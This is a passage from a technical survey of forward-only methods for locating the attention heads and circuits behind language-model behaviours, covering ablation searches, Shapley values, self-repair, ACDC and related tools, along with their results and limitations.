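The sweep is also an imperfect standard. It measured each head on 100 questions, so its third, fourth and fifth choices may be due to chance. The greedy search and the single sweep share only three of their five maths heads. Low recall therefore partly reflects disagreement between two noisy rankings of heads with small effects.

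If several heads do the same job, two searches could find different sets whose removal breaks the behaviour to a similar degree, and neither search would have found all the heads that support it. Damage from removing a set of five is evidence that the set contains something important. To find out which members matter, the researcher has to remove them separately and in combination. This takes only 31 evaluations, one for each non-empty subset.

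*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) did this for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. In Qwen, removing one head lowered the log-probability of the right arithmetic answer by 0.26, most of the 0.36 drop from removing all five heads. In Llama, the damage to digit questions came from five heads with effects between 0.10 and 0.18.

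Quirke also tried to recover the heads from random subsets, first with 256 subsets of 32 heads and then with 1,024 subsets of 8. A sparse regression similar to the Lasso found the dominant arithmetic head in Qwen and the strongest digit head in Llama, but not all the top-five sets. In several Llama and Mistral cases, the effects also tailed off gradually instead of dropping sharply after a few heads. Compressed sensing then loses its advantage, because there is no small set of heads to recover. The image-reading heads that Kim and colleagues studied show the same problem more clearly.

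The regression always produces a ranking, even if no head matters. Bair and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for heads behind hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Removing the top five lowered accuracy by only 0.5, 3.2 and 2.6 points respectively, and neither the sweep nor the greedy search found heads whose removal lowered it much more. The search's failure became clear only when they removed the chosen heads and measured the effect.

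### Heads that every behaviour needs

A head can have a large effect on a behaviour without being specific to it. Bair and colleagues found a few "universal heads", usually in the first or second layer, whose removal damages many abilities. All three Llama models and two of the Qwen models had some. Removing head 29 in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B (counting from 0) lowered GSM8K accuracy from 78.5% to 1.2% and accuracy on both coding tests to zero. Without this head, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on maths problems, and on one coding test it always wrote a function that checks for prime numbers.

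The search sometimes returned universal heads, which Bair and colleagues removed before reporting heads for a task. Recognising such heads requires testing the candidates on unrelated tasks. Even then, a head can be specific to something other than the intended ability. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing head 14 in layer 0 lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 60.4% to 23.7%, about the level of guessing. It also ruined scores on the hazardous-knowledge tests, which use a similar format, but lowered GSM8K accuracy by only 1.3 points. This head seems to support answering multiple-choice knowledge questions on any subject.

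Universal heads also interfere with the search for other heads. Llama-3.1-8B has two heads whose removal reduces GSM8K accuracy almost to zero. If each head is removed in two of the 100 runs, up to four runs collapse, and about 80 other heads are removed in one of those four. The regression can attribute the collapse to the universal head, because that head's other run collapsed too. But accuracy can't fall below zero, so removing a maths head in a collapsed run has almost no further effect, and only that head's other run provides useful evidence about it.

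## Components whose effects depend on each other

When either of two attention heads, A and B, is enough to produce an answer, ablating only one leaves the output measure unchanged, but ablating both lowers it by 1. A sweep that ablates one head at a time therefore measures zero effect for each and misses both, however many prompts the researcher uses.

Ablating random subsets of heads can reveal the pair, because some runs ablate both heads. The bias formula for Subsampling gives each head an estimated effect of size $p$, the chance that a run ablates any given head.

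Small values of $p$ also make the pair's effect hard to distinguish from noise. In 1,000 runs at $p = 0.1$, about 100 ablate A and about ten of those also ablate B, so the estimate of 0.1 has a standard error of at least 0.03. At $p = 0.03$, which worked well for Kramár and colleagues, only about one run in 1,000 ablates both heads, so the estimate of 0.03 is no larger than its standard error.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. A head's Shapley value is the drop that follows its removal, averaged over all possible orders of removing the heads one at a time. In half of the orders, A is removed first and there is no drop, and in the other half B is already gone, so removing A causes a drop of 1. Each head's value is therefore 0.5, and the two values add up to the full effect of removing the pair.

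The table extends the example to larger groups of $k$ heads, any one of which is enough to produce the behaviour. Ablating random subsets gives each head an estimated effect of $p^{k-1}$, the chance that a run ablates all the others, while each head's Shapley value is $1/k$.

| Interchangeable heads | Ablated alone | Random subsets, p = 0.1 | Random subsets, p = 0.5 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
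| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Restoring clean activations in a corrupted run would find both heads if both are active on the clean prompt. It misses B if B is inactive when A is active, because B's clean activation then contains little of the answer.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

GPT-2 Small has backup heads that contribute more when certain other heads are removed. Earlier researchers had identified eight backups for the three heads that copy the right name in the John and Mary task. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three copying heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution to this lead rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the copying heads and the backups together did 1.9 times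 as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

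One earlier explanation was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. This model's training did not use dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole cause.

The repair is incomplete, and McGrath and colleagues note that this leaves some signal for automated ablation. However, the signal is harder to detect. If repair hides 70% of an effect, measuring the remaining 30% with the same relative precision takes about 11 times as many prompts.

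*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested individual attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. Rushing and Nanda compared each head's direct effect on the correct next token's score with the drop in that score when they replaced the head's output. If a head contributes 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's whole contribution, so the model predicted the token better without the head.

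Some of this repair comes from a rescaling step, in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing its output. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Zero ablation tends to change the stream's size most. Fixing the divisor at its value from the unmodified run removes this source of repair and requires no gradients.

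Rushing and Nanda expect searches to find the important components despite most self-repair, because a few components have far larger effects than the rest and still stand out when self-repair hides part of those effects. Mistakes are more likely near the cutoff, where a search may exclude a component because self-repair greatly reduces its measured effect, and include a weaker one whose effect isn't reduced.

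### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a "backup" component was already responding to the component it compensates for, and that ablation only changes the signal it responds to. The word "backup" suggests instead that it switches on when the other component fails.

They tested this by varying the signal's strength instead of deleting it. Four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to the value they take on the opposite statement, and measured how much other small components, such as single neurons, contributed at each step. They describe a component's contribution as a straight line:

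$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value. The constant "own" is the component's contribution at the halfway point, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the component's contribution depends on the signal. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight.

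The components' contributions changed roughly linearly with $\lambda$. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at two held-out values with a median error of 9% of each component's range, whereas the contribution of a component that switches on would stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten testable heads in the John and Mary circuit followed the same linear pattern, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues' results also fit a gradual response, because the backups contributed more with each copying head they removed.

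A counterweight can still have no effect in the intact model. If "own" is 0.3 and $\gamma$ is −0.3, its contribution is zero at the normal value and 0.3 at the halfway point, so a single ablation doesn't detect it. If "own" is 0.1, the component normally contributes −0.2, and a researcher can find it with a sweep by keeping negative effects. The straight-line law makes only some hidden components easier to find. Ahmad and colleagues establish the law mainly on one task, at one answer position.

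### Removing one component to find another

Gong and colleagues designed a search for backups that needs only forward passes. The researcher first ablates each candidate in the intact model, then removes a known set of important heads and ablates each candidate again. Each candidate's score is how much its effect grows. With the three copying heads as the known set, GPT-2 Small has 141 other heads, so the search takes two evaluations per candidate plus two baselines, or 284 in total.

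This method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% for single ablation and 66.5% for the best gradient-based score from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, below the 50% expected by chance.

They also checked that the top eight heads were doing the repair. After removing the copying heads, they held these eight at their normal outputs so that they could not compensate. This lowered the right name's lead by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead. The evidence from other settings is weaker. Over 12 tests that removed other sets of heads, the rank agreement between the growth scores and measured repair averaged only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

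The main limitation is that the researcher must already know which components to remove together. If A and B compensate for each other completely, ablating components one at a time identifies neither, and testing every pair among 1,024 heads would take 523,776 evaluations. For heads that write the answer to the output, the direct effect can help find candidates, because it stays large even when ablating the head changes nothing.

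Greedy joint ablation, the repeated sweep that Bair and colleagues used as a baseline, builds the set as it goes. If $L(S)$ is the damage from ablating the set $S$, the next head is

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \left[L(S \cup \{h\}) - L(S)\right]$$

The search scores each head with the previously selected heads removed, so a backup head can score highly once the search has selected the heads it compensates for.

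In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) used this search on five language models. Each prompt contained a website's domain name and IP address, and the model had to repeat one of them. They measured damage as the fall in the log-probability of the answer's first token. To save compute, they searched only the 30 heads with the largest individual effects. They stopped after ten heads, or earlier if the next head added less than 5% of the first head's damage. Choosing ten heads this way takes at most 255 joint tests after the initial sweep, compared with 11,475 for a greedy search over all 1,152 heads in their largest candidate pool.

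They compared the result with a list of 20 heads chosen by testing heads individually. The two sets shared only three to five heads in each model, although ablating either did similar damage. Redundancy could explain this, but so could the different selection rules. When choosing the 20, they favoured heads that passed patching tests and mattered less for unrelated questions, while the greedy search selected only for damage.

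Limiting the search to 30 heads also excludes the clearest cases of redundancy, because A and B each have no effect alone and so would not be among the 30. Searching every head would not solve this, because removing either A or B does no further damage while the other remains, which leaves a greedy search no basis for selecting either one first. Greedy search works better on imperfect redundancy, where the first head has enough effect on its own to be selected and removing it exposes the effect of the second.

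### Shapley values for image filters

Shapley values need no starting set because they average over every order of removal. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied them to the filters of image networks. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ filters and $V(S)$ the network's performance when only the filters in $S$ work normally. The value of filter $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

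The numerator is the gain in performance from adding filter $i$ to a set of other filters. The formula averages this gain over all sets of the same size, then averages over the sizes. Calculating the values exactly would require testing every possible set, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate them in three steps.

The first is to sample random orders. They shuffle the filters, remove them one at a time by mean ablation and record the drop in performance after each removal. Each order gives one measurement for every filter, and averaging a filter's measurements over many orders gives an unbiased estimate.

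The second is early truncation, which stops testing a removal order once performance falls below a threshold and records zero effect for the remaining filters. By then the network has lost so many filters and performs so badly that removing more makes almost no difference. Truncation reduces the number of evaluations by nearly a factor of ten.

The third uses a multi-armed bandit rule to decide which filters to keep sampling. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to identify the 100 most important filters, so they didn't need an exact value for each one. They kept a confidence interval for every filter and stopped sampling a filter once its whole interval lay above or below the current estimate for the filter ranked 100th. They continued until no filters were left to sample.

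On SqueezeNet, a network with 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling took on the order of 100,000 samples per filter. The bandit rule needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters, and its ranking correlated at 0.988 with the one from ordinary sampling. Truncation reduced the compute by roughly another factor of ten. The method still takes far more compute than a sweep. At 10,000 samples per filter, it would need about 30 million evaluations, or 3 million with truncation, while a sweep needs 2,976.

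Ghorbani and Zou ranked the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, by Shapley value. Removing the top ten lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. The top-ranked filters clearly matter, but this comparison can't show that accounting for interactions helped to identify them, because a filter with a large effect on its own also gets a high Shapley value.

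Shapley values may also give redundant components relatively less credit in a large network than in the two-head example. The tenfold saving from truncation suggests that the network fails after losing about a tenth of its filters. If so, a filter that is essential on its own receives credit only when it falls in the first tenth of a removal order, which happens 10% of the time. With two interchangeable filters, the one removed later receives credit only when both fall in the first tenth, which happens about 1% of the time, and the other receives none. If every such removal causes the same drop, the essential filter's value is 20 times that of either interchangeable filter, compared with twice in the two-head example. Testing the rest of each order wouldn't help, because the network has already failed.

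The method treats the network as a black box, so it would work without gradients, though both of these networks are differentiable. In *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) used the same three steps to choose which filters to freeze while a network learns new tasks.

### Estimating interactions with decision trees

A Shapley value shows that a head matters but not which other heads its effect depends on. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate such interactions in *ProxySPEX*. They developed the method mainly to find which combinations of words influence a model's output, but also applied it to attention heads.

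In each run, the researcher ablates a random subset of about half the heads and records the output. The researcher then fits gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from which heads were left intact. These are small decision trees fitted in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. Fitting them requires no gradients from the language model.

One tree can represent A and B exactly. It first checks whether A works and, if so, predicts 1. Otherwise it checks B, and predicts 1 if B works and 0 if it doesn't. ProxySPEX converts the trees into a formula with a separate term for each head and each interaction. If $a$ and $b$ are 1 for a working head and −1 for an ablated one, the formula for this tree is

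$$\text{output} = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}a + \tfrac{1}{4}b - \tfrac{1}{4}ab$$

The last term is the interaction, which keeps the output at 1 when both heads work, the same as when only one does. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest terms, and about 200 were enough in two tests on words and images.

The trees find an interaction more easily when its members also have terms of their own, as A and B do. Butler and colleagues found this pattern in two tasks where they masked words or parts of images. For the strongest interactions, more than 80% of the combinations formed by removing one member were also among the strongest terms. In simulations without this pattern, the trees did worse. If two heads help only when both work or neither does, their interaction would be hard for the trees to find, because the formula contains $ab$ but neither $a$ nor $b$, and checking one head alone doesn't help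 predict the outcome.

Butler and colleagues tested attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B using multiple-choice questions on US history. They studied three groups of three neighbouring layers, with 96 heads in each group. For each group, they measured accuracy with 5,000 random subsets of heads, then used the fitted formula to choose which heads to keep. The pruned models answered new questions more accurately than models pruned with the Lasso, which estimates only separate effects, and more accurately than the best of 5,000 random subsets. This held for every group of layers and every number of retained heads tested.

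The two-head formula suggests why the interactions help with pruning. The Lasso would give A and B equal positive scores, so both would be kept, whereas the interaction term shows that one is enough. The test set had only 111 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 or 5 points, and the consistency of the advantage is better evidence than any single comparison. The gain also took a lot of compute, since the 5,000 subsets outnumber the 4,560 possible pairs among 96 heads and took about two and a half hours per group on one H100 GPU.

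Bair and colleagues later compared ProxySPEX with their own method, which also uses the Lasso, at finding maths heads in the same model. ProxySPEX used 500 evaluations to search the 96 heads in layers 14 to 16, and removing the five heads it chose lowered GSM8K accuracy by 41.9 points. Their method searched all 1,024 heads and achieved a drop of 41.1 points with 300 evaluations and 34.1 points with 100. They conclude that estimating interactions is unnecessary for finding these heads.

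In the comparison, ProxySPEX had a tenth of its original number of evaluations but also a much smaller area to search, which included the two strongest maths heads. Those two heads have large effects that a first-order method can detect, so the test provides little evidence about redundant heads. If each run ablates 2% of the heads at random, 100 runs have only about a 4% chance of ever ablating a particular pair together, so a search with these settings would almost always miss A and B.

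## Searching for the connections between components

Suppose a sweep finds that two heads, A and B, both matter to a behaviour. A might pass information to B, or each might write to the output independently. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by patching the heads one at a time, so they have to test the connection between them. A set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour is called a circuit.

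In a transformer, a component is connected to every later component that reads the residual stream, however many layers lie between them. Patching A's whole output changes what all of them read, while patching the connection from A to B changes only what B reads. B's input is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote, so the researcher subtracts A's clean output $a$ from it and adds the corrupted output $a'$:

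$$x_B^{\text{patched}} = x_B - a + a'$$

Patching only the connection from component A to component B changes B's input, while all the other components still receive A's clean output. For example, if patching A's whole output lowers the output measure by 3, patching only its connection to B lowers it by 2, and patching only its connection to the final output lowers it by 1, then two thirds of A's effect passes through B and the remaining third is direct.

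Researchers can also patch a connection into only B's queries or keys, which affects which positions B attends to, or only its values, which affects what information it copies from them. Path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the effects of chosen sets of connections, such as a route through several heads.

The number of connections grows roughly as the square of the number of components. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and 507,904 connections between heads in different layers, before counting queries, keys and values separately. At 100 passes a second, testing each connection on 100 prompt pairs would take almost six days, compared with 17 minutes for testing each head.

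### Removing connections one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which starts with the whole model and removes unimportant connections as it goes:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every activation.
2. Start at the output. Take one incoming connection, replace the value it carries with the corrupted one, and run the model on the clean prompts.
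3. If the output measure changes by less than a threshold, remove the connection permanently, so that it carries the corrupted value in every later test. Otherwise, restore it.
4. After testing all the connections into the output, move back to the component before it and test its incoming connections. Continue until the search reaches the input.

The usual measure is the KL divergence from the intact model's output. If $H$ is the circuit so far and $D(H)$ is its average divergence, ACDC removes a connection $e$ when

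$$D(H \setminus e) - D(H) < \tau$$

Once a component has lost all its outgoing connections, it can't affect the output, so the connections into it can go as well.

The threshold $\tau$ limits the damage from each removal but not the total, which can add up when the search removes thousands of connections. Conmy and colleagues tried different settings on a four-layer model that completes Python documentation by writing the name of the function's next argument. In the table, a positive score difference means that the model gives the right name the higher score on average.

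| Circuit | Connections | KL divergence | Score difference, right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Drawn by hand in earlier work | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

With the higher threshold, ACDC found almost the same circuit that earlier researchers had drawn by hand. Neither of these circuits can do the task, but the circuit with 258 connections can. Agreement with a hand-drawn circuit is therefore weak evidence that a search has found everything the behaviour depends on.

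### How well ACDC recovers known circuits

Conmy and colleagues still needed a standard for judging ACDC's results, so they compared them with circuits from earlier manual work. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small, ACDC kept nine heads, all of which belong to the 26-head circuit that researchers had found by hand. Another task asks the model to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Here ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of them in the known circuit. That circuit has 262 connections in their version, so ACDC missed most of them, but it found all five types of component.

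Each of these results is for a single threshold. To compare settings over many thresholds, Conmy and colleagues used a score that is 1 if a setting perfectly separates the known circuit's connections from the rest and about 0.5 if it does no better than guessing.

| Replacement and measure | John and Mary | Years | Python documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted values, KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.982 |
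| Corrupted values, the task's own measure | 0.589 | 0.461 | 0.972 |
| Zeros, KL divergence | 0.539 | 0.701 | 0.906 |

The run that kept 68 correct connections depended on a favourable threshold, because it used the task's own measure, which did no better than guessing over the full range of thresholds. Corrupted values with KL divergence worked best on these three tasks. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, however, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros and scored only 0.679 and 0.200 with corrupted values. These two models are the only ones in the comparison whose true circuits are known for certain.

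The choice of measure also determines whether ACDC can find heads that work against the right answer. Removing such a head increases the right name's lead, so a search designed to preserve this lead always discards the head. With KL divergence, ACDC found these heads in the John and Mary task, but only at a very low threshold. The resulting circuit had 443 connections and included several heads that the manual work had not reported.

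The order of testing matters when components can replace each other. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. ACDC removes whichever head it tests first, because the other still works, and then keeps the second. This is better than greedy joint ablation, which gives no basis for selecting either head, but it still omits half of the circuit. Order also mattered in a trained two-layer model, where testing the heads in each layer from the lowest number to the highest gave better results.

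Speed depends on the threshold and on how finely the researcher divides the model. The nine-head search, which used 50 sentences and treated each head as a single unit, took 8 minutes on an A100 GPU. Searches that kept more than 10% of the connections sometimes took several hours.

### The same search at lower precision

*PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes each ACDC test faster instead of reducing the number of tests. It starts from the observation that 8-bit arithmetic is faster than 32-bit but ruins the search. Patching one connection usually changes the output only slightly, and that change can disappear when it is rounded to zero or added to a much larger number in the residual stream.

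PAHQ therefore uses 32 bits to compute the head that sends the connection under test, and 8 bits for the other heads. Components other than heads use 16 bits. The 32-bit weights stay in the computer's main memory until the search requires them. The connection under test determines which head's weights are required, so the program can load them while the GPU does the 8-bit calculations.

The table gives results for the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small. The times are for a threshold of 0.001. The recovery score is the same kind as in the previous table, with KL divergence as the measure.

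| Version of ACDC | Time | Memory | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99 minutes | 6.23 GB | 0.98 |
| 8-bit throughout | 28 minutes | 4.15 GB | 0.53 |
| PAHQ | 21 minutes | 4.24 GB | 0.96 |

PAHQ was almost five times as fast as ordinary ACDC and recovered the known circuit nearly as well. On the other two tasks, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.87 and from 0.95 to 0.89. Wang and colleagues' baseline of 0.98 is higher than the 0.869 that Conmy and colleagues reported, so scores can be compared only within each paper. Most of the speedup came from the loading schedule. Without it, the search took 94 minutes, because moving weights to the GPU used up nearly all the time that lower precision had saved.

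A fivefold speed-up helps, but the number of connections still grows with the square of the number of components. Wang and colleagues also ran PAHQ on larger versions of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL. Ordinary ACDC was too slow to run on these models, so there is no direct measure of how much accuracy PAHQ lost on them.

A model such as EGG computes in integers from the start, so if a patched value disappears in rounding, the connection really has no effect on that prompt. In PAHQ, this would be a measurement error, because the model under study uses 32-bit numbers.

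### Searching over whole sets of components

ACDC never reconsiders a removal, so an early mistake can force it to keep components it would otherwise not need. An alternative is to score and improve complete sets of components. *Explaining the Explainer* (Van Breda and Acar, 2026) does this with a method called PATCHES, applied to a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding an equation that fits a table of numbers. PATCHES searches the encoder for the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that lead the model to write operators such as sin, log or +. It does not test the connections between these components.

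The search uses CMA-ES, a form of evolution strategy. It represents each candidate circuit as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each component, and a number above 0.5 means the component is patched out. In each generation, it draws 40 lists from a normal distribution, scores them with forward passes, and moves the distribution towards the best. It also estimates which numbers tend to rise or fall together in good candidates, so it can change several components at once. After 250 generations, the search has drawn 10,000 candidates.

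The search minimises

$$F(C) = |C| + 100 \sum_i \max(0,\; T_i - S_i(C))$$

where $|C|$ is the number of components in the circuit, $S_i$ is its performance on measure $i$, and $T_i$ is the required level. Falling one percentage point short of a requirement costs as much as keeping one extra component.

Van Breda and Acar compared PATCHES with iterative patching, which resembles ACDC but removes whole components. Iterative patching tests components one at a time, removes those that seem unnecessary, and alternates between backward and forward sweeps until nothing changes. PATCHES found the smaller circuit in 22 of the 24 settings where they ran both methods, with an average of 66 components compared with 83. The circuits were the same size in one setting, and in the other iterative patching found the smaller one, with 56 components compared with 57. They don't report how the methods compare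 in computation, but PATCHES probably needs far more. The encoder has only about 117 components, so one sweep of iterative patching takes at most 117 tests.

The effects of individual components were a poor guide to these circuits. Van Breda and Acar patched the whole encoder, then restored components in order of their individual effects on the sin operator. Performance did not improve until they had restored about 50 components, and they needed to restore nearly all of them to reach the required level.

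Only 13 of the 28 PATCHES circuits passed all three tests. To pass, a circuit had to perform nearly as well by itself as the full model, the model had to fail without it, and every component in it had to be necessary. Several circuits failed because patching did not remove enough information. For addition, the model still had the right operator among its top three choices 99% of the time when every component was patched with values from other equations.

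A circuit could also pass the performance test by always favouring the target operator, because every test equation contained it. This happened with mean patching for addition and multiplication, where the search returned circuits with no components. Van Breda and Acar excluded those cases. The same bias may explain why one log circuit ranked the right operator first for 66% of equations, compared with 31% for the full model. Testing that circuit on equations without a log would show whether it favours log even when log is wrong.

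### A search built for another purpose

*BOSCH* (Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2026) searches for a set of heads in a language model to limit to the most recent 1,024 tokens, in order to save memory without losing the model's ability to use long texts. Each candidate is a list of ones and zeros that records which heads keep their full range. The search scores a candidate by hiding a fact in a long text and checking with one forward pass whether the model predicts the answer.

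A direct search over hundreds of heads would rarely make progress, because a change to one randomly chosen head is less likely to help as the number of heads grows. Ghaddar and colleagues put the practical limit at about 50 yes-or-no choices, so they split the search into stages. They first search each layer separately, from the top of the model down, to measure how much performance drops when some of that layer's heads become short-range. They then assign more of the short-range heads to layers where the drop is small. Finally, they search groups of similar layers together to choose the exact heads.

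In Qwen3-8B, some heads share keys and values and have to change together, which leaves 288 groups to choose from. The two search stages take up to 7,200 evaluations, 25 times as many as testing each group separately. The extra evaluations led to better sets. With 75% of the heads converted, the model scored 72.7% on tests of finding facts in long texts, compared with 64.9% for the best of six methods that rank heads only once. The unmodified model scored 99.1%.

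The chosen sets also changed with the number of heads to convert. If heads had a fixed order of importance, every head converted at 50% would also be converted at 75%. In the four models tested, 15% or 16% of the heads in the smaller set were missing from the larger one. This suggests that the best choice for one head depends on which others are converted, although randomness in the search could explain part of the difference.

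A researcher could adapt BOSCH for localization by ablating heads instead of shortening their range. The heads that the search does not ablate would be candidates for the behaviour, but each would need its own test, because the search might have kept one of two interchangeable heads by chance. Extending BOSCH or PATCHES to connections would be much harder. For the roughly 33,000 connections in GPT-2 Small, the table that CMA-ES uses to track which choices go together would have about a billion entries.

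### Tracing connections without patching

Some methods infer connections from a single ordinary run. A head's attention score for a token depends on the residual stream at two positions. Because each stream is a sum of earlier outputs, the score splits into one term for each pair of senders, leaving out rescaling and the encoding of word order:

$$\text{score} = \Big(\sum_u a_u\Big)^{\top} W \Big(\sum_v b_v\Big) = \sum_{u,v} a_u^{\top} W b_v$$

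Here $a_u$ and $b_v$ are the outputs of components $u$ and $v$ at the two positions, and $W$ combines the head's query and key weights. A large term suggests that those two components led the head to attend to that token.

ACC++ (Franco and colleagues, 2026) traces the flow of information through a model using the query and key weights of its attention heads. It splits these weights into separate directions with a singular value decomposition and needs only one forward pass (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*). That makes it practical to find a separate circuit for every prompt, which would take thousands of passes with ACDC.

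The trace records what the model computed on that run, but it does not test what would happen if a connection carried something else. Attention weights depend only on differences between scores, so a component that raises every token's score equally can have large terms in the trace without changing the weights. The head may also not influence the answer, or another head may compensate when the connection is broken. A researcher can use the trace to choose connections to patch, but only patching would show that the behaviour depends on them.

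### When different inputs give different circuits

Franco and colleagues found that circuits for individual John and Mary prompts fall into families that match the sentence templates, which might suggest that the model uses a different mechanism for each family. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this kind of inference on a simpler task, in which the model sees a random sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and must continue with "D".

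They divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common tokens, and added a control condition that mixed tokens according to their frequency. They then ran ACDC three times for each condition in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. Judged by structure alone, the models seemed to copy rare and common tokens differently.

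When each circuit was run on the other bands' tokens, however, connections that ACDC had found for only one band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also worked, which suggests that the models represent rare and common tokens in compatible ways. Even repeated searches within one band found different circuits that performed the same function.

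The toy model with two interchangeable heads suggests how this can happen. When several connections can do the same job, small differences between prompts can change which ones survive ACDC's sequence of tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This gives a more stable circuit but can discard real alternatives. If three connections are fully interchangeable and each of three runs keeps one at random, there is a 22% chance that the runs all keep different ones, in which case the final circuit includes none of them.

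The way researchers test a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search removed. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, so a circuit can appear to work because of connections the search left out.

Failing to find different mechanisms is convincing only if the method can detect them when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by training small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to ignore it and recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue in the prompt. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the method found circuits that differed in both structure and function in all six.

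On the copying task, the tests could reliably detect an advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for a circuit's own band, depending on the model. They could have missed smaller differences, or differences at particular token positions. Copying also requires the same operation for rare and common tokens, so a shared mechanism is unsurprising. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results, but other tasks may well use different mechanisms for different inputs. For the John and Mary families, a researcher could run each family's circuit on the other families' prompts, which takes few passes once the circuits are known.

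## How forward-only estimates compare with gradient-based ones

Researchers with access to gradients usually rank components by attribution patching, then patch the top ones directly. Forward-only searches follow the same two steps but need many more passes to produce the ranking. A fair comparison has to count the passes in both steps, because a poor ranking makes the second step longer.

### The comparison on Pythia models

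Kramár and colleagues published such a comparison in March 2024. Their measure, the cost of verified recall, is the number of forward passes needed to find the $K$ components with the largest true effects. It includes the passes used to estimate the effects and those used to test components one at a time, from the highest estimate down, until all $K$ are found. If the correct order were known in advance, finding them would take exactly $K$ passes.

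This measure penalises false negatives far more than false alarms. Suppose a method takes three passes to rank the components, and it puts nine of the ten most important ones in the first nine places but the tenth at rank 400. Finding the first nine takes 12 passes, and finding all ten takes 403. A component wrongly ranked near the top adds only one pass, because testing it directly reveals the mistake.

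The experiments used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The components were either neurons or the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, each at a single token position. Three tests used a single prompt pair each: Barcelona and Beijing, a version of the John and Mary task, and two unrelated passages of text. Two others used larger sets, with 120 pairs for the names task and 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an".

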